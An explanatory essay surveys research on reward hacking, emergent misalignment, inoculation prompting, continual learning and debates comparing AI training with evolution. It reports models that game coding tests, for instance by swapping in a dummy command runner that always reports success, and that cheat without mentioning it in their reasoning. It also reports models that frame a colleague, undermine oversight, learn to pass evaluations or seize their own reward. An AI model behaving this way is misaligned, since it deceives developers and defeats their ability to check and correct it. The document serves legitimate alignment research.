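*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a reward that taught models things nobody had asked for. A student who trains an agent to hide its use of AI, by contrast, intends that result. CyberScoop reported that 21 people worked on the study, some of them from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

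*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the study worked. The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it knowledge of a few ways to make coding tests report success without solving the problem, either through the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, such as invented articles about the tricks. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models and in which the tricks worked. Finally, they tested the models on situations unrelated to those tasks.

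The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave more generally, even though the reward had scored only the coding tests. They considered harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight and safety research. This is another case of emergent misalignment. Bad examples in a model's context can also cause it, but here the change was in the weights and would carry over to new conversations.

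Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models, and all four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks. Wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one test, a version of Olmo 7B framed a colleague for its own benefit in 65% of trials, while a second training run with the same design did so in 39%. Across all the tests, the two runs averaged only 12.8% and 10.0%.

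In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks without telling them about any ways to cheat. Both learned to cheat anyway. GPT-OSS passed one set of tests by replacing the program that ran commands with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests of broader misconduct stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

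The choice of models probably doesn't explain this, because both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on bad examples. Their best guess is that varied tasks taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition to cheat. They also suspect that the synthetic documents in earlier experiments may have taught models to associate cheating with a malicious character. But their training may have been too weak, and nearly all their tasks involved software. A reader of their post replied that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and gone unpublished, so published results may make it look more common than it is.

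### Why rewards pass on mistakes

The policy gradient, the method that trained Cursor Tab, helps to explain why an error in a reward can spread. The reward is the only part of the update that represents what the developers meant, and a faked solution that passes the tests earns the same reward as a real one. The update then changes whichever weights made the action more likely, and some of those weights also affect behaviour outside the task.

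Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer evidence on why general misbehaviour may be easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject. They found that a model can represent the narrow kind, but that the general kind fits the training data better and holds up better when the model is disturbed. To train the narrow kind, they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence.

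A more effective training method does not remove this problem. Adding hints to scores made Wang and colleagues' agent much better at learning its users' tastes, and would presumably help just as much in teaching an agent to conceal its work, if the user kept asking for that. A weak reward would have left the agent less useful, but also with less developed bad habits.

### Permission to cheat as a remedy

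According to Yudelson and Ivanov, three remedies worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers add a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable on this task, and leave it out when they later use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* illustrates the idea with a toy example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the prompt tells the model that it always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the trained model answers in capitals but still uses English. Because the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, training does less to make it a general habit. Similarly, a model that cheats with permission can learn that it is following an instruction, while one that cheats despite a ban may learn to disregard rules. A separate paper, also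 called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), proposed the technique for cases where developers cannot afford to correct a faulty training signal.

In Anthropic's study, inoculated models still cheated on the coding tasks, but the cheating did not spread to broader misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) confirmed this with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that a model could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without the extra instruction became clearly more misaligned, while those that learned with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), even the cheating depended on the prompt. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

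Other results are less clear. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation, but acknowledged that their models misbehaved too rarely to show much either way. Strict instructions not to cheat may do harm, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's study, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Yudelson and Ivanov saw no such effect from severe warnings against cheating. Their models cheated less for a short time and then went back to it. Anthropic also notes that a good inoculation prompt is hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect of inoculation.

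Developers can also change the reward by penalising detected cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares such penalties with inoculation, in coding and in a medical chat that partly rewarded sycophancy. Its best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole. The penalties depend on detecting the cheating, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in GPT-4o.

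All these remedies require control over the training, so a developer whose model will keep learning from its users might want to protect it beforehand. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model seemed to accept this idea, defending reward hacking in debates and approving of its own cheating. But when reinforcement learning then taught it to cheat, it scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models trained without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

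Similar documents did work when they linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model had not already associated with cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more reliably than they can override an old one, at least at the scale they tested. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prepare a model for rewards that someone else will set.

### Hidden misconduct and rollbacks

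A developer who only asked the model about reward hacking would have thought the preparation had succeeded. Reading a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals cheating, as with GPT-OSS, which often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But Golechha and colleagues found that one of their Olmo models cheated without mentioning it, and did so more often under a stronger KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty may keep a model closer to the version its developers tested but make its remaining faults harder to see.

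Misconduct can also appear only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 2.1% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer in the form of Python code, the rate was 43.3%. A safety test without coding cues would have missed nearly all of the misaligned answers.

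The same problem affects attempts to repair a model with more training. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned from insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models then did well on standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the earlier code. After inoculation, prompts that looked like the inoculation prompt could also bring out misconduct, even when they had the opposite meaning. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the effect was weaker when the models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning, as they usually do in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's production training may therefore leave less of this misconduct, though MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misconduct that depended on context after ordinary safety training.

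Restoring old weights, as OpenAI did, avoids this difficulty because the old version never learned the behaviour. However, the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more useful learning is lost with it. If a system updates every five hours and its developers discover a problem after ten days, restoring the version from before the problem discards 48 updates, including everything useful in them. Restarting a personal agent that adapts in about 10 sessions loses less, but if the user still wants what the first agent learned, the next one will probably learn it too.

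## What developers can adjust in each loop, compared with what evolution could

OpenAI undid GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the old weights, which took about a day. Evolution has no comparable way to undo what a person has learned. The table compares six levers, or ways that evolution or a developer can influence what a learner comes to do or value.

| Lever | Human learning (what evolution could adjust) | Text memory | Self-supervised weight updates | Continual reinforcement learning |
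|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The brain's wiring at birth, through genes | Weights at release, which already hold knowledge and trained habits | The same, plus which weights can change and how fast | Weights at release |
| Learning signal | Innate drives | None; the model's trained judgement decides what to save | Prediction error, or votes and notes that the model produces | A reward function that developers write |
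| Changing the signal during learning | Impossible within a lifetime | No signal to change, though developers can rewrite the instructions for taking notes | Possible, but prediction error favours no outcome | Possible before every cycle |
| Choice of experience | Only indirectly, through drives such as curiosity | Developers can filter what the agent reads and saves | Developers can filter the text that causes updates | Developers can choose which users and interactions count |
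| Inspection | None | Anyone with access can read the notes | Tests and probes, since nobody can simply read the new weights | The same, plus records of what earned reward |
| Reversal | None | Delete one note or restore an old file | Clear the memory or restore old weights | Restore old weights, which loses good lessons too |

Developers can also intervene far more often than evolution can. With five-hour cycles like Composer's, a model would go through about 44,000 updates in a 25-year human generation. In that time evolution gets one chance to alter the human reward system, through differences in who has children. A developer who reviewed the reward function only once a month would get 300 chances, though the model would go through about 146 updates between reviews. Extra chances help only if someone notices a problem, and tests can miss one. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in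 OpenAI's A/B tests.

The starting state may be the most underrated row. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes says he thinks a language model nearly always produces a particular word because a person would have written it in similar circumstances. He thinks an AI built like a brain would produce the word because it served a plan that the system wanted as a result of its past rewards. If he is right, a language model has many human habits before it receives any reward. Evolution could not copy habits into a newborn, so it had to rely much more on drives.

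Evolution may still be ahead in what its rewards can respond to. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that the human drives behind morality and self-image respond to what happens inside the brain, and not only to behaviour. For example, a person can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will discover. Composer's reward depends on how users react, so a fault they don't notice doesn't lower it. Developers could add a probe that reads the model's internal states to the reward, but training might then teach the model to evade the probe.

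The other advantage is that the reward calculation can be protected from the learning it drives. The brainstem and hypothalamus calculate reward, and in *Reward Is Not Enough* Byrnes describes them as doing more or less no learning. If they learned to maximise the signal they calculate, they could produce a high signal whatever the animal did. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says they can rewire somewhat, but far less than the cortex can. Cursor's reward rule is also outside the model it trains, but the majority vote in Zuo and colleagues' method is not, because each update changes the network that produces the next votes.

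### Pope's case against learning from evolution

Some AI researchers treat human history as a warning, even though the table makes developers look much better placed than evolution. They fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many fields at once while the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Evolution took millions of years to build the human brain. Human abilities then grew enormously in a short time, and people used some of them to have fewer children.

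Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human progress was so abrupt for reasons peculiar to evolution. An animal learns all its life, but when it dies nearly everything it learned is lost, and only its genes carry over. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the genome. Progress sped up abruptly because culture let people pass on some of the learning that had been lost. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

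To repeat this, Pope says, a developer would have to build a learner whose training objective leaves out human values, much as the brain's mixture of reward and prediction error leaves out reproductive success. The developer would then have to let it learn about a billion times as much as the outer loop does, and leave it alone. Pope compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps, where other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions except to avoid doing the same.

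He adds that such a design would be a poor way to build capable AI anyway. One well-known meta-learning method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

An agent that learns in use by saving notes fits Pope's account of culture rather closely, since only what it writes down survives the session. The resulting jump in capability should be smaller than the human one, because the model starts every session with most of its knowledge already in its weights, while a child starts with very little.

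A memory like the one in Titans meets more of Pope's conditions. It learns from prediction error, which doesn't account for human values, and it updates at every token. Pope suggests looking for any part of a system that updates about a billion times more often than the outer loop. A thousand copies of such a model, each reading a million tokens between releases, would together make a billion updates. But most of the model's weights stay fixed, and clearing the memory discards what it learned. Composer is further from Pope's description because its reward is meant to measure what people want, and Cursor's staff step in when it fails.

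Developers can choose whether to leave the learner alone, and some may do so because supervision is expensive. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution in forecasts about AI. It argues that the same standard would rule out almost any historical comparison once someone understood the mechanism behind it. Pope's conditions seem more useful as a checklist than as a reason to stop citing evolution.

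Pope also rejects the common description of humans as trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one, where their training misfires. He argues that a person alive today is a fresh training run on different data, so someone who grows up with ice cream learns from ice cream. The human case therefore provides no example of a finished model behaving badly in a new setting. But a model that updates its weights in use is not finished either. Each new job trains it further on different data, which makes the human case more relevant to it.

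Pope worried that systems that refine their training data could drift away from human values through strange feedback loops. He thought the choice of data affects a model's values much more than the choice of training algorithm does. He still considered the risk manageable because, in his view, training a model to do something in one situation mostly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Later experiments on emergent misalignment count against this view, because training on insecure code made models misbehave more generally. The effect has been harder to reproduce with reward hacking, so his rule may hold more often than those experiments suggest.

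### Belrose and Pope on innate drives

Later in 2023, Nora Belrose and Pope went further in the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes quotes and answers it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

Belrose and Pope start from how people raise children. Parents cannot see or edit a child's synapses, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments that appeal to innate drives. These tools are crude, yet most people take on the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. The drives must be fairly simple to fit in the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of data, most of it unrelated to reward. By comparison, a language model with 70 billion weights typically takes up 140 gigabytes.

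Developers have better tools than evolution had. They can calculate which change to each weight would make a behaviour more likely. They control everything the model sees during training, and they can run the same test thousands of times, wiping the model's memory between runs. Belrose and Pope write, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system". If a small, fixed set of drives and imperfect parenting can produce decent adults, developers ought to do at least as well.

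Byrnes disputes what the human case proves, because he thinks children become decent mostly through innate drives to fit in and imitate people they admire, and less through their parents' efforts. The human case would then be evidence that a good reward function works, but nobody knows how to write that function. Byrnes guesses that the drives related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), which is short, but that doesn't help anyone who doesn't know what to write. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* still describes the problem as unsolved.

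Rewards based on human feedback do not copy innate drives either. They capture adults' preferences, which have been shaped by years of learning. Byrnes gives the example of laughter, which he suspects begins with an odd mechanism in the hypothalamus involving hormones and other signals. People rating a chatbot's jokes would pass on their adult sense of humour, not that mechanism. This need not be bad for developers. Byrnes concedes that a reward function might capture adults' preferences well, but says that anyone who believes so should argue for it directly.

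Some of the advantages that Belrose and Pope list depend on the model staying the same. A brain-like AI that learns continuously would be different after reading the morning newspaper, so test results from the day before might no longer apply. Developers of Composer or OpenClaw-RL could partly solve this by saving a copy of the weights and starting every test from it. The tests would then be repeatable, but the results would be for the saved copy, not the version people use a week later.

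Belrose and Pope also expect training to remove any secret plan to harm people, because the circuits that hold the plan could do something useful instead. Byrnes answers that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it or losing it. He guesses that this is because TD learning edits desires more crudely than gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's weights. If so, their argument could still hold for language models. But Dubiński and colleagues' models still showed some misconduct after training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, which suggests that gradient descent does not reliably remove tendencies that the training data don't trigger.

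The two sides also made different points about access to the weights. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the weights is a long way from understanding them. Pope replied in the discussion of *Quick takes* that he and Belrose had meant that access to the weights makes training more precise, even if nobody knows how the network works inside. Both points seem right. Access to the weights gives developers much more control over what a learning signal does to a model, but it helps them much less with inspecting the model.

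Byrnes finds many of Belrose and Pope's claims plausible for AI trained like the language models of 2023, but he doesn't expect the most powerful future systems to resemble those models. Continual reinforcement learning makes language models somewhat more like the AI he has in mind, because their weights keep changing in response to reward.

### Byrnes's story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead compares the genome to the source code that developers write, including the reward function. He compares a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained system. Evolution matches, at most, an automated search for a few good settings in the code. On this view, developers should compare themselves with someone who designed the genome on purpose.

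In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) calls this imaginary designer Ev. She lives 100,000 years ago and wants people to have high inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on their genes, including through relatives). She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of sensible drives. Pain discourages injury. Sweet food is rewarding, especially when a person is hungry. Novelty is pleasant, which gets people to explore. She tests her design in the Africa of her time, adjusts a few settings, finds that it works, and leaves.

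People in 2025 still have their evolved drives, and they still enjoy sugar and sex. But they have invented ice cream and hormonal contraception, and they satisfy their taste for exploration by playing video games indoors. Some care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Some dislike their evolved drives and take Ozempic to reduce their appetite, or Adderall to change how they pay attention.

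Humans changed the world until the same drives led to different behaviour, but the reward function evolution gave them did not break. Byrnes sees a drift over the generations towards things that satisfy the drives more directly. He attributes it to whole societies having better technology and plenty of time, and does not think that each person is trying to maximise reward. He has no wish to take cocaine, for example.

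He thinks social drives have been harder to satisfy artificially, so most people's deepest values still depend on other people. He worries that this could change as AI companions improve, and notes that Character.ai, which offers them, reported 20,000 queries a second. An AI with human-like social drives could also be vulnerable to artificial substitutes.

Appetite drugs also have a possible AI equivalent in wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward. After a reader complained that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* had left out wireheading, one of the essay's writers agreed that continual learning makes it more likely. A model that learns on the job could find out how its reward works and how to access it.

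Byrnes takes seriously the objection that real developers can supervise their systems. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, or about 175 million five-hour cycles, without a single check, whereas Cursor noticed much sooner that Composer was editing less code. Byrnes has less confidence in tests before release. He says he is still radically uncertain about what future humanity will be like, even though he has observed a great deal of human behaviour and his own mind from the inside.

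People can go on learning without any new data. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no program to check their proofs. Byrnes credits their discernment, meaning their sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. He describes it as "a bit like an internal loss function" (a loss is a number that training tries to reduce). Mathematicians find confusion unsatisfying, sometimes for years, and keep working until the idea makes sense. Their discernment also improves with practice, even though nobody supplies the right answers.

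In an agent with text memory, the model's judgement about which lessons to save has a similar function. Without denying that language models had some discernment, Byrnes complained in 2025 that their corrections built up only during training or within one context window, whereas a person who spots a mistaken belief can drop it for good, and a scientific field can remove it from the next textbook. Agents that delete or rewrite their own notes can now do some of this. Developers cannot write discernment down as they would a reward function, so they have to influence it through the model's earlier training.

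### Whether evolution's reward system failed

Discernment and experiment can correct a false belief, but it is less clear what would correct a bad value. In a 2022 argument that Byrnes quotes at length, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that when an AI believes something false, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief, but nothing in the world similarly corrects values that suit only the training situations. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its values do.

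Soares uses the same human example in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry, not knowing that eating helped them pass on their genes. Once people could understand genetic fitness, they still chose food for its taste rather than to increase their fitness, and they invented condoms. He points out that the resulting preferences are peculiar, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. He expects AI systems to end up with similarly odd substitutes for whatever their developers rewarded.

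Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think evolution did much better than this. As Byrnes summarises their essays, most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep their populations stable, but people have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets, which would be a spectacular success in terms of fitness. Byrnes points out that people still do not want genetic fitness for its own sake. If they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

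He also thinks the dispute has no answer, because it depends on what Ev was trying to do. Nobody can say whether she would be pleased if people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, since she is fictional and evolution never had an intention that anyone could consult. Byrnes does conclude from the story that she would be surprised.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Evolution did not make people pursue fitness as a goal, but it did give them drives that have kept the species going through enormous changes. A developer may be content with similar success in a coding assistant, which can be useful without caring about its maker's aims. That would be less reassuring in a system that can transform its own circumstances, since the gap between the drives evolution gave people and fitness widened as people gained that power. Developers do at least know what they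 intended, and can compare the results with it while the system is still learning.

Beren Millidge and Pope also argue that values carry over better than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than to know how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly plague can still firmly oppose making one. A model that has learned this preference could apply it to abilities it does not yet have. Byrnes accepts that this would work if the preference were robust, but doubts that the preference would survive as the model repeatedly acquired new concepts and options.

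### Who has the last word on a model's values

With frozen weights, developers do not have to settle that question entirely in advance. They train the model, correct its behaviour, test it and release the version they tested, so their safety training comes last. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning removes this "last-mover advantage", because what the model learns from its work comes after everything its developers did. The essay compares deployment to an extra stage of training whose objective is for the model to do well at its assigned job.

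Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept or reject its answers. When CodeBot refuses to write attack code, users object that they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

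Suppose 95% of these users are honest and 5% are criminals. Let helping an honest user be worth 1, helping a criminal −100, and refusing 0. Giving in is then worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on average, so CodeBot should keep refusing. But a satisfied criminal sends the same signal as a satisfied honest user, so if that signal is +1, CodeBot receives +1 every time it gives in.

The damage could extend beyond requests of this kind. The Oxford piece points out that the weights behind a model's refusals are not separate from the weights behind its skills, so learning a new skill can overwrite part of its safety training. The piece suggests separating the parts that should stay stable from those that may change, but this is still an idea, not an established design.

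Tests before release also become less informative. Developers can put a model through thousands of artificial scenarios, but an agent's memory after several months of work is harder to imitate. They could make the records long enough, but would have difficulty reproducing the way one event led to another, such as an early misunderstanding that affected dozens of later decisions. Testing the live system at intervals would help, but it would be expensive, and the Oxford piece warns that a system that learns from its tests may learn to pass them.

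Developers could also lose the ability to withhold knowledge from a model. Some filter dangerous material out of a model's initial training text, but an agent that keeps learning could pick that material up while working. A malicious user could also supply it in pieces that each look harmless, whereas a company that trains a model on a customer's data can at least inspect the whole dataset first.

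Developers who lose the final say still have some influence. They too can keep training the model, and they may notice faults in real use that no test would have revealed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists faster correction as a possible benefit, but adds that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach values well. It also suggests that an agent with a detailed memory could explain its actions more fully, provided it was honest.

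### Bounded and legible updates

According to the same essay, how much of this matters depends on how bounded and how legible the updates are. An update process is bounded to the extent that it limits how far the system can move from the version developers tested, and legible to the extent that people can read what the system has learned.

Developers can read a notes file and limit its length. They can't read the memory in Titans, but clearing it returns the system to its tested state. Repeated weight updates like Composer's are hard to read, and nothing in the basic method stops them from accumulating.

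Suppose CodeBot refuses 99% of requests for attack code at first. It is updated every five hours, and each update reduces the odds of a refusal by 1%. After one update it refuses 98.99%, a change too small for any ordinary test to detect. After 500 updates, or about 104 days, it refuses 39%. Preventing this requires a limit on the total change from the tested version, because a limit on the size of each update would still let small changes add up.

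The Oxford piece proposes such limits, called "drift bounds", with a new evaluation whenever a system crosses one. KL divergence, an obvious way to measure drift, averages over many prompts and so can miss a large change on a few. A model that behaved completely differently on one prompt in 10,000, with a divergence of 10 nats there and none elsewhere, would have an average of only 0.001 nats, far less than ordinary fine-tuning produced in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. A drift bound would therefore need separate measurements on the prompts that matter most for safety.

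Developers can undo harmful changes more precisely when what the system has learned is stored as readable text. They can delete a harmful document, but the Oxford piece compares removing harm from the weights to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. Researchers might eventually identify the parts of a network that produce refusals and check that those parts still work after each batch of updates, but current methods for finding them assume that the network is not changing. Developers can also miss harm in text they can read, since the coding strategies that halved Qwen's refusals looked innocent.

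According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose updates are both unbounded and opaque. They might use such agents internally and release tested snapshots. But if developers of open models released unbounded agents that were much more capable, other companies would be under pressure to follow. And if Byrnes is right that inventing new fields of knowledge requires weight updates, teams on the most ambitious research projects would have a reason to accept the risk, though notes might be enough for most office work.

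### Character training where no reward runs

Once deployed, an agent that learns only through notes has no reward for its developers to adjust, so they influence what it comes to value mainly through character training.

Developers usually write a description of the character they want, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and then turn it into training material. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model revises answers to fit written principles and then trains on the revisions. Training may also reward answers that fit the description. The reward stops at release, but the resulting dispositions remain in the weights and affect every later session. A careful and honest coding agent is more likely to record how to start the database than to record that test failures can be ignored.

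In Byrnes's comparison, character training corresponds to something that happens during a person's life, not to the genome. Evolution could supply only the drives from which a character might develop, and the rest depended on families and chance, whereas developers can aim at the finished character. That is an advantage if the character lasts, but results so far are mixed. In Menon and colleagues' pressure test, newer models mostly kept their assigned goals, though several lost them after reading a bad transcript. Jose and Stastny tried to prepare Llama for rewards that would teach it to cheat, but the attempt did not work.

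For a model whose weights keep changing, developers could repeat the training, as in the daily sessions that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests. A simple calculation shows what such sessions would need to achieve. Let g be how far the logarithm of CodeBot's odds of refusing has fallen below its tested value. Each day's work adds d to g, and character training then removes a fraction k of the total:

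g ← (1 − k)(g + d)

The two influences balance when g = d(1 − k)/k. With the five-hour updates above, d is about 0.048. If each session of character training recovers 10% of the lost ground (k = 0.1), CodeBot's refusals settle at about 98%. If it recovers only 1%, they fall towards 45%. So even weak training could hold a model near its tested behaviour if developers repeated it often enough, but below some strength it would only slow the decline. The real value of k is unknown and would probably differ between dispositions.

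Developers cannot do quite the same for an agent with frozen weights. They can load the description of its character along with its notes at the start of each session, or give the notes to a newly trained version of the model. The new version would inherit whatever the old one had chosen to write, including its mistakes, so the notes would need checking as well. Checking them might also help developers learn what the agent values. A reader of the essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember could reveal its values better than its answers do, because it would be harder to fake.
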